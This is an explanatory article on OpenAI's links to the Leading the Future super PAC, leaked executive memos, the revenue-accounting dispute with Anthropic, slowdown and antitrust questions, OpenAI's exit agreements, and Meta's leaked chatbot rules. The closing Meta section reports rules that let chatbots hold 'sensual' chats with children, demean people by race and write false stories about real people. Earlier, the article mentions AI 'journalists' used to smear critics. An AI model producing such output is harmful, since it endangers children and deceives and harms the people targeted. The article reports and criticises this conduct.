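Staff complained to OpenAI's global affairs team under Chris Lehane, who is responsible for its dealings with governments. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed him to clarify OpenAI's connection to the super PAC, an employee said in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. They were also unhappy with some of the company's own lobbying, including its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

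OpenAI staff warned on Slack that the super PAC's aggressive politics were damaging the company's reputation and could drive talented colleagues to rivals such as Anthropic, according to *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026), a short summary of the Semafor report in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm. OpenAI's leaders had reason to take the warning seriously, because Anthropic was recruiting the same people and its executives were publicly asking for stricter rules.

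Staff already had many reasons to object to the super PAC's tactics. Obsolete, where Lovely publishes commentary critical of the AI industry, listed the main incidents. The Midas Project, a watchdog, found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. In May, WIRED reported that marketing agencies acting for Build American AI were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 a video to present China's AI progress as a threat.

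On 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of a blog post that the company published that day as *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). According to the post, OpenAI had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and had no employee-funded political committee. Employees could donate to political groups or advise them, but they spoke only for themselves, and the same applied to the Brockmans. It also said that OpenAI did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations". The post added in bold, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company’s views."

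Some of the staff who had complained were pleased. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, said employees could now show the post to congressional staff. The post also criticised astroturfing (passing off a paid campaign as a grassroots one), which Jain took as criticism of Leading the Future. Days later, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts on X. One of them, "John Doomer", posed as an opponent of AI and posted violent messages.

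The post may have been a response to questions from reporters as well as pressure from OpenAI's own researchers. On 28 May, Build American AI publicly criticised an Illinois AI bill's requirement for outside audits of the most advanced models. The criticism drew fresh attention to Brockman's donations, and he responded the same day by denying that OpenAI funded Leading the Future.

### What Brockman backed down on

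Ten days after the blog post, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company" and that it had become a great distraction for people there. He said he and his wife had donated $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

Greg Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation, but the phrase "at this time" in his message left him free to change his mind. In the published part of the message, he did not apologise for the first donation or criticise the super PAC's aims. He had already said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

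Semafor credited employees in its headline with forcing him to do this, and his own words partly support that, since the harm he regretted was to the company and its people. The warning about losing staff to Anthropic would also have worried any executive at OpenAI. But Leading the Future had told the Times in February that the second donation would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. It was already overdue when employees confronted Lehane in May, so Brockman may have had doubts before then, or staff may have been complaining for longer than reporters knew.

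The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, attributed the reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. That is probably right, though the group benefits from saying so. Some of the outside pressure came too late to influence the reversal. For example, about a hundred Democratic campaign workers signed a letter urging their party to refuse Leading the Future's money, but they wrote it in September, three months after Brockman's message.

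The leaks also came too late to have caused Brockman's decision, but they may have made it harder to reverse. If he changed his mind after 30 September, anyone could hold his June message against him, whereas in July only his colleagues could have.

Leading the Future still had plenty of money after his decision. In late October it reported $34 million in cash across its network, after spending $7.4 million on general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into closely contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how much the public disliked AI and its data centres. That would explain the limited spending better than the absence of one donation.

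### Where the accounts of OpenAI's role conflict

OpenAI and a manager in the super PAC network disagree about whether the company gave it money. On 3 May Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, texted Transformer that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". When later asked how the work was divided, he wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", although the funders dealt directly with Moffat and Vlasto. A spokesperson for Leading the Future replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffat and Vlasto made all the decisions.

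Leamer most likely wrote "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman. He also said that Leading the Future funds Build American AI, so some of Brockman's money could have reached Leamer that way. This would be consistent with another OpenAI statement, that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Public records support OpenAI's account of the super PAC, since they list the Brockmans as the donors, but they cannot establish whether OpenAI donated to the nonprofit.

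If Leamer was being careless, that still matters, because he ran part of the network and apparently thought of the company and its president as the same donor. His texts are weaker evidence that OpenAI had influence, because he was describing relationships between his funders and his bosses and gave no example of a decision that OpenAI had affected.

The reports about Lehane are mostly consistent with OpenAI's June post, which says in the present tense that OpenAI "does not direct" Leading the Future. The Wall Street Journal reported that he took part in early conversations about the need to shape policies friendly to the industry, and WIRED reported that he "helped set up" the super PAC. He told WIRED that he was no longer involved and had given the group no feedback since its launch. An OpenAI spokesperson said that people had consulted him while they were setting the group up. The post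 leaves out that OpenAI's head of government relations had helped to create the group, which many readers would have wanted to know.

OpenAI's earlier denial is harder to defend. In May a spokesperson told WIRED that the company had "not provided funding or any other support" to either group. Lehane's advice on creating a super PAC is surely support. OpenAI could answer that he gave it as a private citizen, but advising on political strategy is very close to what the company pays him to do. The June post did not repeat the phrase about support.

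Some people in Washington go further and believe that Lehane chose Vlasto to help run the super PAC. Vlasto had been the main spokesman for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that Lehane reportedly helped create. When Transformer asked about the choice, neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it. The lack of a denial makes the claim a bit more likely, but companies decline to answer questions for many reasons.

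The June post's claim about "visibility" is also doubtful. Brockman knew enough about the super PAC's spending to disagree with some of it. He also told staff in June that he had been thinking hard about "how to turn the ship on it". He may have meant the super PAC's behaviour or only the trouble it was causing at OpenAI. If he meant the first, OpenAI's president thought he might be able to change the group's course ten days after the company said it did not direct the group. The two statements are consistent only if Brockman's role as a donor is treated as separate from his role as president.

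Brockman had said that his donations were personal, but in February he told WIRED that they served OpenAI's mission. These statements are compatible, because a person can spend his own money on a goal he shares with his employer. But the second statement makes it less surprising that people took the donations as a sign of what OpenAI wanted.

Leading the Future's positions also moved in the same direction as OpenAI's. After employees complained, OpenAI dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. Build American AI then endorsed SB 315, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against its sponsor, Bores. These changes could reflect OpenAI's influence. But Build American AI endorsed SB 315 only after it had passed, when opposing it would have achieved little, and the network kept funding candidates who opposed strict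 regulation. If OpenAI had been directing the super PAC, its actions would probably have been more consistent.

### Employees' donations to the other side

The June statement satisfied some employees about the company's position, but it did not stop Leading the Future from spending Brockman's first $25 million. The Guardrails Alliance, which opposes Leading the Future and backs candidates who support AI regulation, launched on 18 June with money from tech workers, labour unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). In July WIRED reported that seven current OpenAI employees had given the alliance more than $215,000.

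Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on limiting AI's harms to society, gave $200,000 of that. Wolfe and two other researchers, Gabriel Wu and Julie Steele, gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe also gave $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores, and $28,000 to three congressional candidates, including Bores. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to those three candidates.

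These are large sums for individuals but tiny compared with Leading the Future's. The Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, roughly 1% of what the main opposing super PAC had taken in. Since one person gave nearly all of the employees' money, the total is weak evidence of how many people at OpenAI felt strongly enough to donate. The donors' jobs probably mattered more than the amounts, because a candidate can point out that some of the people who study AI's dangers at OpenAI are giving money to oppose its president.

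Altman had not responded publicly to the donations by mid-July. Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, thought the donations reflected well on OpenAI in one way, because employees evidently felt able to oppose their leaders openly. Relations with some safety staff were much worse by 9 October, when OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" (AP, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

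### Who speaks for OpenAI in Washington

OpenAI wants people to judge its policy by its public statements and actions, but politicians seem to have paid more attention to its executives' funding of Leading the Future. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, told an OpenAI employee on X that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. He said the offices saw the super PAC as "the real voice of OpenAI" because the company's top executives funded it. Kasten is one observer, but Jain wanted a post to show congressional staff, which suggests that employees knew of the same problem.

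A company can benefit from this confusion. Theodore Schleifer, who helped break the story of Brockman's reversal, has said that when an executive donates in a personal capacity, "you can have it both ways". The company can disown the donation when it is embarrassing and take credit for it with politicians who like it. Obsolete argued that OpenAI was doing this deliberately, and that its leaders had put layers between themselves and the dirty tricks so that employees would not feel responsible.

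That theory explains why OpenAI worked so hard to reassure its own staff, but it fits less well with OpenAI's support for SB 315 and its backing in September for two federal bills that would require independent audits of AI companies. A company trying to kill regulation by any means would be unlikely to support these bills. More plausibly, OpenAI's leaders found the ambiguity useful at first, then found it too damaging as staff and the public turned against the super PAC.

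Personal political giving by executives is normal, and OpenAI could not easily forbid it. The rule that protected Brockman also protected Cerón Uribe, who might have lost his right to oppose Brockman under a stricter rule. But a president's donations affect a company far more than a researcher's do. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that monitors corporate political spending, said that boards should consider the risk to a company's reputation when executives' political activity overlaps with its business. Brockman's political activity clearly overlapped with OpenAI's business, and his donations were unusually large. By comparison, Altman's largest political donation in 2025 was $7,000.

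The separation is harder to believe because Lehane, by his own account, advised Brockman "in a very general way" on political spending. Brockman's job has also grown since then. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported in August that he was becoming more involved at every level of the company, which makes it even harder to think of him as a private donor.

Anthropic has handled its political money a little differently. It gave millions of dollars in its own name to a nonprofit associated with Public First, a super PAC network that opposes Leading the Future, on the condition that none of it went to elections. Outsiders can therefore hold the company responsible for the gift. But Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million, so a congressional office could just as easily mistake that network's views for Anthropic's. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's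 Influence Operation* (2026) counted company and individual donations together, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Brockman, Altman and other large donors giving more than $180 million ahead of the midterms.

### What staff learned before the public

Kwon previewed the blog post to employees the same day it came out, which gave them very little advantage over anyone else. Companies have good reasons to preview announcements to staff, because employees dislike learning their employer's views from the news and may have to answer questions about them. According to Lehane, OpenAI had also used internal posts to tell staff that it did not directly fund super PACs.

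Brockman's message differed in that it took more than three months to become public. In mid-July, Fearn still described Brockman's $25 million as half of a $50 million commitment, without mentioning that Brockman had told colleagues in June that he did not plan to pay the rest. Candidates deciding that summer whether to support AI regulation would also have thought the rest was coming. A super PAC's influence depends partly on how much politicians think it can spend, so the unpaid $25 million could still have frightened some of them.

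A donor has no general duty to announce that he has stopped giving. Public FEC filings showed that the second payment had not arrived, but not whether it was merely late. Brockman had defended his donations in public on 28 May, so he could have announced the change in public too. He may have wanted to avoid embarrassing the super PAC less than two weeks before the New York primary, though that would not explain why he was still silent in September. OpenAI had promised in its June post to be transparent if its approach to political giving changed, but the promise covered only the company's own money.

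## OpenAI's messages to staff on rivals, revenue and slowing development

Brockman's message about the super PAC mattered most to politicians. Three other messages to OpenAI's staff, sent from December 2025 to September 2026, dealt with the company's rivals, its revenue and how fast it should build new models. Investors had more reason to read these, and regulators had reason to read the last.

### The "code red" memo

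In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which beat ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Altman first warned staff to expect "rough vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds". Then, on 1 December, he sent a memo declaring a "code red", as Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. The Information reported the memo almost immediately, and a person who knew of it told Bloomberg that Altman had called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT.

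Altman delayed work on advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. He wanted staff to work instead on ChatGPT's speed, reliability, personalisation and image generation, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025). OpenAI was counting on advertising and online shopping to help it break even by 2030, so an investor reading the memo would have learned that the company was putting off income to defend its main product.

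OpenAI made little effort to play the memo down. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, posted publicly about the new focus, and the following week Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, explained the code red to reporters. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reported that the code red would last eight weeks and end with a product release in late January. It also noted that OpenAI had declared code reds before, over the Chinese company DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, so the phrase was probably less alarming to staff than to outsiders.

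OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, within two weeks of the memo, and a new image generator on 16 December. Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI had started on GPT-5.2 months before the memo, and that Simo credited the extra resources from the code red only with helping the launch.

Nobody has shown that the leak affected a share price. OpenAI had no listed shares, and although Google's had soared, PPC Land linked the rise to the release of Gemini in November, before the memo was written. There is also no sign that the leak hurt OpenAI's fundraising. The company was hoping to raise another $100 billion. Disney announced a $1 billion investment less than two weeks after the memo, and by April Amazon had announced one of $50 billion. Some investors may have asked for better terms after reading about the code red, but none has said so publicly.

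The evidence on departures is stronger, though it concerns the decision rather than the leak. *"Code Red" memo triggers strategic reorganization at OpenAI* (Gülen, 2026) summarised a Financial Times report based on interviews with ten current and former employees. They said the company was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT, and that researchers on other projects were getting less funding than they asked for, or none. Jerry Tworek, a vice president who had led work on OpenAI's first reasoning model, left in January 2026 to try "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that the company remained committed to long-term research.

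Tworek's departure fits this account well, but the other two don't. The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025, before the memo. Andrea Vallone, who went to Anthropic, had studied how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress, so a shift of resources towards ChatGPT is not an obvious reason for her to leave. Employees would also have learned of the code red at work even if the memo had not leaked.

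### What Dresser told staff about Anthropic's revenue

On 12 April 2026, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's new chief revenue officer, sent staff a memo about competition for business customers, and the press had obtained it by the next day. Much of the memo was about cloud companies, which sell AI models to their own customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026), Dresser called demand through OpenAI's new partnership with Amazon "frankly staggering". She wrote that the older partnership with Microsoft had been "foundational to our success" but had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are".

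She also accused Anthropic of using accounting methods that made its revenue "look bigger than it is". She estimated the excess at about $8 billion, according to Nusca (2026) in *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections*.

The dispute was over annualised revenue, which projects a short period's sales over a whole year. Both companies calculate it by multiplying roughly four weeks of revenue by 13, but they differ in how they count sales through cloud partners. Under gross accounting, a company records everything the customer paid and lists the partner's cut as an expense, while under net accounting it records only what it receives itself.

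Accountants choose between the methods by determining who is the "principal" in the sale, which roughly means who controls the service and is responsible for delivering it. A principal reports gross revenue, while an agent, who only arranges the sale, reports net. Anthropic regards itself as the principal. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026) that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and on what they argue to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

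Suppose a customer spends $100 on a model through a cloud partner. The table uses the shares that reporters have published for each company.

| $100 sale | AI company receives | Revenue if counted gross | Revenue if counted net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, through Amazon or Google | $84 | $100 (Anthropic's method) | $84 |
| An OpenAI model, through Microsoft's Azure | $20 | $100 | $20 (OpenAI's method) |

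The choice of accounting method doesn't change how much money either company has. Anthropic is left with $84 whether it reports $84 in revenue or $100 in revenue and a $16 expense. But the choice affects OpenAI's reported revenue far more than Anthropic's, because OpenAI receives so little of each Azure sale.

The figures in Anthropic's confidential prospectus make Dresser's $8 billion hard to believe. Reuters obtained the prospectus in September, and 龙 summarised its findings in Chinese in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Sales through Amazon and Google made up 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, and the two companies' cut came to about $351 million. Subtracting that cut would have reduced Anthropic's total by about 8%. A source who knew the company's finances had given Axios a range of 6% to 10%.

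When Dresser wrote, Anthropic's revenue was roughly $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. Eight per cent of that is about $2 billion, a quarter of what she claimed. Anthropic's reliance on cloud partners had barely changed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) put their share of revenue at 48% for the first half of 2026.

The $8 billion may have started as a figure about OpenAI. Two days before the memo, Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*, reported that the two methods produced a discrepancy of up to $8 billion, which he explained was how much OpenAI would add to its own annualised revenue by counting gross. That is a good reason to say that the headline figures understated OpenAI's sales relative to Anthropic's, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's figure was $8 billion too high. The matching numbers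 could be a coincidence, but a mix-up seems likelier.

Dresser's broader complaint, that people were comparing unlike numbers, was correct. She had a reason to make it to sales staff, who presumably had to answer customers asking whether Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI. Nusca described both companies as making their cases to future investors. Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had told both investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions. Anthropic replied that it followed established accounting rules.

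The memo had no visible effect on Anthropic's fundraising, since the company raised its $65 billion round the following month. No one has linked the memo to a resignation or to a move in Microsoft's or Amazon's shares. Microsoft declined to comment, but it had been describing OpenAI as a competitor since 2024, so the memo is unlikely to have surprised it.

### How OpenAI later counted its own revenue

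In September 2026 OpenAI gave investors a revenue figure calculated by Anthropic's method. Axios reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was "nearing $70 billion". Nine days later Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, reported that the company had "grossed up" the number because investors wanted to compare it directly with Anthropic's. By OpenAI's usual method the figure was $50 billion.

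This is defensible if OpenAI clearly labelled the number for the investors who received it, though it looks hypocritical after Dresser's memo. A fair comparison requires restating one company's revenue by the other's method. The larger number became a problem when it reached the press without an explanation. The episode also weakens the charge that gross counting is a trick, since OpenAI evidently thought it was a reasonable way to compare the two companies.

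Technology shares fell on Thursday 8 October, partly because investors had adjusted OpenAI's figures for comparison and reached lower estimates, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. But the number that contributed to the fall came from a disclosure to investors, not a message to staff.

The argument over gross and net also distracted people from a larger problem with annualised revenue. Anthropic's annualised figure had passed $9 billion by the end of 2025, about twice its actual revenue for that year. Both numbers can be right, because sales were growing so fast that the last few weeks were far above the year's average. OpenAI expected about $35 billion of actual revenue in 2026, half of the annualised $70 billion it hoped to reach by December. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, said that companies could count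 partner sales either way if they did so consistently, and that investors were wrong to focus on annualised revenue at all.

### Altman's message about slowing down

In the second week of September 2026, Altman told a companywide meeting that OpenAI might slow its development of advanced AI, possibly together with several other companies. He acknowledged that some might not agree. Bloomberg reported his remarks, and Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* relayed them on 11 September. OpenAI had already slowed some model development and paused some internal training over safety concerns.

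OpenAI's leaders had already raised the idea publicly. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had recently argued in a post that AI companies should coordinate to slow down when necessary, and that voluntary slowing should become normal until they had common safety standards. Altman had said in July that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, according to 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI考虑放缓尖端AI开发 奥特曼希望其他公司也能跟进* (2026). The new information in the leak was that Altman was telling his own staff to expect a slowdown, which is better evidence that he was serious than another public warning would have been.

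Altman had reasons to reassure staff. On the Tuesday of that week Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 150 million views. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, pointed to a less noble reason to slow down. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position gives up less by delaying a large training run. However, the shortage doesn't explain why Altman wanted rivals to slow down too, unless he wanted to avoid falling behind them.

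Public statements followed within two weeks. Wallstreetcn reported on 22 September that OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing testing each other's models for safety risks, and on 24 September that they had jointly called for a slowdown and international coordination, which put them at odds with Trump. Such a call commits a company to much less than an actual slowdown would. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads Anthropic's October prospectus as unconditionally accepting only the part of a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" that places evaluators inside the company. On this reading, Anthropic would take the other steps only if the whole industry did.

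No report has connected Altman's remarks to a fall in share prices, a change in OpenAI's fundraising or a resignation from OpenAI (Coxon was leaving Anthropic). Such an effect would be hard to isolate because Pachocki's post, Coxon's accusation and the joint statement all appeared within a few weeks.

### The antitrust problem

OpenAI can legally slow down on its own, but agreeing with a competitor that both will slow down could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to hold back better products fairly clearly restrains trade. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would be legal. People familiar with the matter warned that substantial safety cooperation between rivals might break the law.

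A good motive does not necessarily protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. The Court rejected this defence, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies that only shared safety tests or agreed on standards would have a better case than companies that agreed on when to release their models. The views of individual members of Congress would not bind a court, so settling whether such agreements are legal would require new legislation.

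Messages to staff matter in antitrust cases because these often depend on proving an understanding between competitors, which few companies write down. In 2010 the truck rental company U-Haul settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had invited its rival Budget to raise prices. The commission's case included instructions from U-Haul's chairman to his managers, and it did not need to show that Budget had accepted the invitation.

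Altman reportedly admitted that some companies might refuse, which suggests that no agreement existed in September. But if several companies later paused at the same time, a lawyer could cite his remarks to argue that they had not decided independently. The leak probably added little to the legal risk, since the joint public statement would be easier to use in court.

### What a stock market listing adds

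OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to go public by the time Altman spoke. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's filing in early June, and PitchBook (2026) confirmed OpenAI's. US law already prohibited them from deceiving private investors, so a misleading memo could have caused legal trouble even before they filed. Going public adds stricter rules about what a company may say and allows many more people to sue.

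The rules first restrict how a company promotes its shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the document is incomplete and that nobody may sell the shares until the registration takes effect. Until then, a company that excites investors by other means risks making an illegal offer, so lawyers usually tell executives to say very little. When *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before its 2004 listing, Google had to add the interview to its prospectus. A leaked memo can create a similar problem without any lawyer having read it. Dresser's description of demand as "staggering" would have been awkward during this period, though a company that had not arranged the leak would have a good defence.

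The prospectus creates the larger risk. People who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if the prospectus misstates or omits something important, and they do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. A memo can show what the company knew. If OpenAI's prospectus described a steady series of new models, and Altman had told staff that the company might pause development, investors could reasonably say that it should have disclosed the possibility.

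If OpenAI were a listed company, the thousands of employees who received a memo like the "code red" would know before shareholders that it was delaying a source of revenue. Those who sold shares on that knowledge could be guilty of insider trading. If the company had told investors to expect advertising income that year, its lawyers would have to consider a public correction, perhaps before the chief executive wrote to staff.

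A listing also makes some leaked claims easier to check. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Futurum Group expected the SEC to examine whether Anthropic should count its cloud sales gross or net, and the SEC normally publishes its correspondence with a company after the review. An executive who tells staff that a listed rival inflates its revenue can expect reporters to check the claim against the rival's audited accounts. The accusation could also hurt the company making it, because PitchBook expected bad news in either prospectus to affect the price of the other company's shares.

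Promises to slow down may become the hardest messages to write. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. If Amodei now told staff that Anthropic would delay that work for safety, the company's lawyers would have to ask whether it also needed to tell shareholders.

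## OpenAI's exit agreements and Meta's chatbot rules

Most leaked messages from executives have embarrassed AI companies without changing how the companies act. Two leaks of working documents had a clearer effect. After OpenAI's exit agreements reached the press in 2024 and Meta's chatbot rules did in 2025, each company quickly withdrew the provision that had caused the most outrage.

### How OpenAI kept former employees quiet

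OpenAI pays its staff largely in equity, or shares in the company, which they earn gradually. Employees expect to keep the shares they have already earned, called "vested" equity, just as they would keep last year's salary. In May 2024, when OpenAI was worth about $80 billion, one person's vested equity could be worth millions.

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI could lose all their vested equity unless they signed a restrictive agreement. According to the key passage, which Willison reproduced, the agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. It also forbade them to reveal that it existed, which helps explain why a policy dating from 2019 stayed out of the press for so long.

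Five days later Vox published some of the documents. Three of them mattered most.

| Document | Who signed for OpenAI | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separation letter | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Required a leaver to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested equity |
| Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreement | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Banned criticism of OpenAI, with no end date |
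| Incorporation papers of the company that handles staff equity | Sam Altman, on 10 April 2023 | Let OpenAI cancel the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, and choose which staff could sell their shares |

The bargain was a strange one. A contract normally requires each side to give something, but OpenAI was offering only equity that the employee had already earned. American courts often refuse to enforce a promise made in return for something the other side already owed, so a leaver with a good lawyer might have been able to challenge the agreement. (OpenAI could have answered that its incorporation papers had always made the equity conditional.)

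Most departing employees signed, and few had time to find a lawyer. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. One person asked for another week and met resistance. Another asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

When one man refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity and instead said it would exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional events at which a private company lets staff sell their shares. Shares in a private company are hard to sell any other way, so he could have held valuable shares for years without being able to turn them into cash.

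### What Altman said he knew

Altman apologised on 18 May, before Vox published the documents. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said the provision should never have been in the exit papers, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In a message to staff that also leaked to Vox, Kwon said that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and that he was to blame for how long it had lasted.

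The signatures made these statements harder to accept. Kwon had signed a letter that plainly stated the threat, and Altman had signed the papers that gave OpenAI its power over the equity. Gizmodo thought the documents suggested that Altman knew about the clauses. His signatures show that he was responsible for the policy, but not what he knew about it. He may not have read the papers closely, since chief executives sign many long legal documents. But the clauses affected the largest part of his employees' pay, and it would be odd if nobody had explained them to him. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the papers without his knowledge, Kwon apologized but did not explain.

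Nothing in the documents contradicts Altman's claim that OpenAI never took anyone's equity. But the claim is a weak defence, because nearly everyone gave in to the threat and OpenAI had no need to carry it out. The claim was also consistent with telling a former employee that he could never sell his equity.

### What OpenAI withdrew, and what it kept

By the evening of 22 May, OpenAI had said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also said it would release former employees from the clauses they had already signed, unless the clause bound both sides, and would notify them.

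OpenAI might eventually have made some of these changes without the leak, since Kwon's team had already noticed the problem. In his first apology, Altman also said the company was already fixing the exit paperwork, and he invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him. But the company was still pressing people to sign that spring, and his offer required each person to ask. OpenAI said it would release past signatories generally and contact them itself only after Vox obtained the documents. Current staff probably had a lot to do with this. Vox's sources described a firestorm inside the company, and employees would have equity at stake when they eventually left.

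At first OpenAI was vague about tender offers. A spokesperson said former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that the company did not expect this to change. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI had decided to treat current and former employees alike in these sales.

Employees were still bound by confidentiality. That month Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher who had refused to sign the exit papers, helped organise an open letter from current and former staff of AI companies, asking for more freedom to warn the public about risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that their accusations were thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer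 suggested that other agreements, signed as a condition of working at OpenAI, might still prevent people from saying more. Or they may have had little more to reveal. Outsiders could not tell which, and this is a drawback of broad confidentiality rules even when a company has nothing to hide.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, the US markets regulator, about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report possible violations to the commission. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR over the wording of a confidentiality form, although it knew of no employee whom the form had stopped from reporting. So the text of OpenAI's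 agreements could in principle have been enough for the SEC to bring a case.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements appears to have become public.

The May 2024 reform made it safer for former employees to criticise OpenAI but did not let them share the company's information. That difference matters in OpenAI's latest dispute with staff. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three dismissed workers say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information.

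### What Meta's rules allowed

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training Meta's chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story, the rules permitted a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation.

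The examples made it difficult to read this rule innocently. One approved an effusive compliment about the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. People at Meta had considered where to set the limit, because they also ruled it unacceptable to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, its standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers. Such a caveat is normal in a manual about the outer limits of what a product may do, but here it meant that people at Meta had reviewed these conversations and judged them acceptable.

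The rules also banned hate speech but let the chatbot demean people on the basis of protected characteristics, for example by writing a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could also write a false story about a living member of the British royal family having a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it said the story was untrue. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow some of this. She pointed out that producing such material is different from letting a user post it.

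According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist.

Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which already prohibited content that sexualised children and sexualised role play between adults and minors. He admitted enforcement had been inconsistent. Stone's explanation is hard to reconcile with the list of approvers, though people do approve 200-page documents without considering every example.

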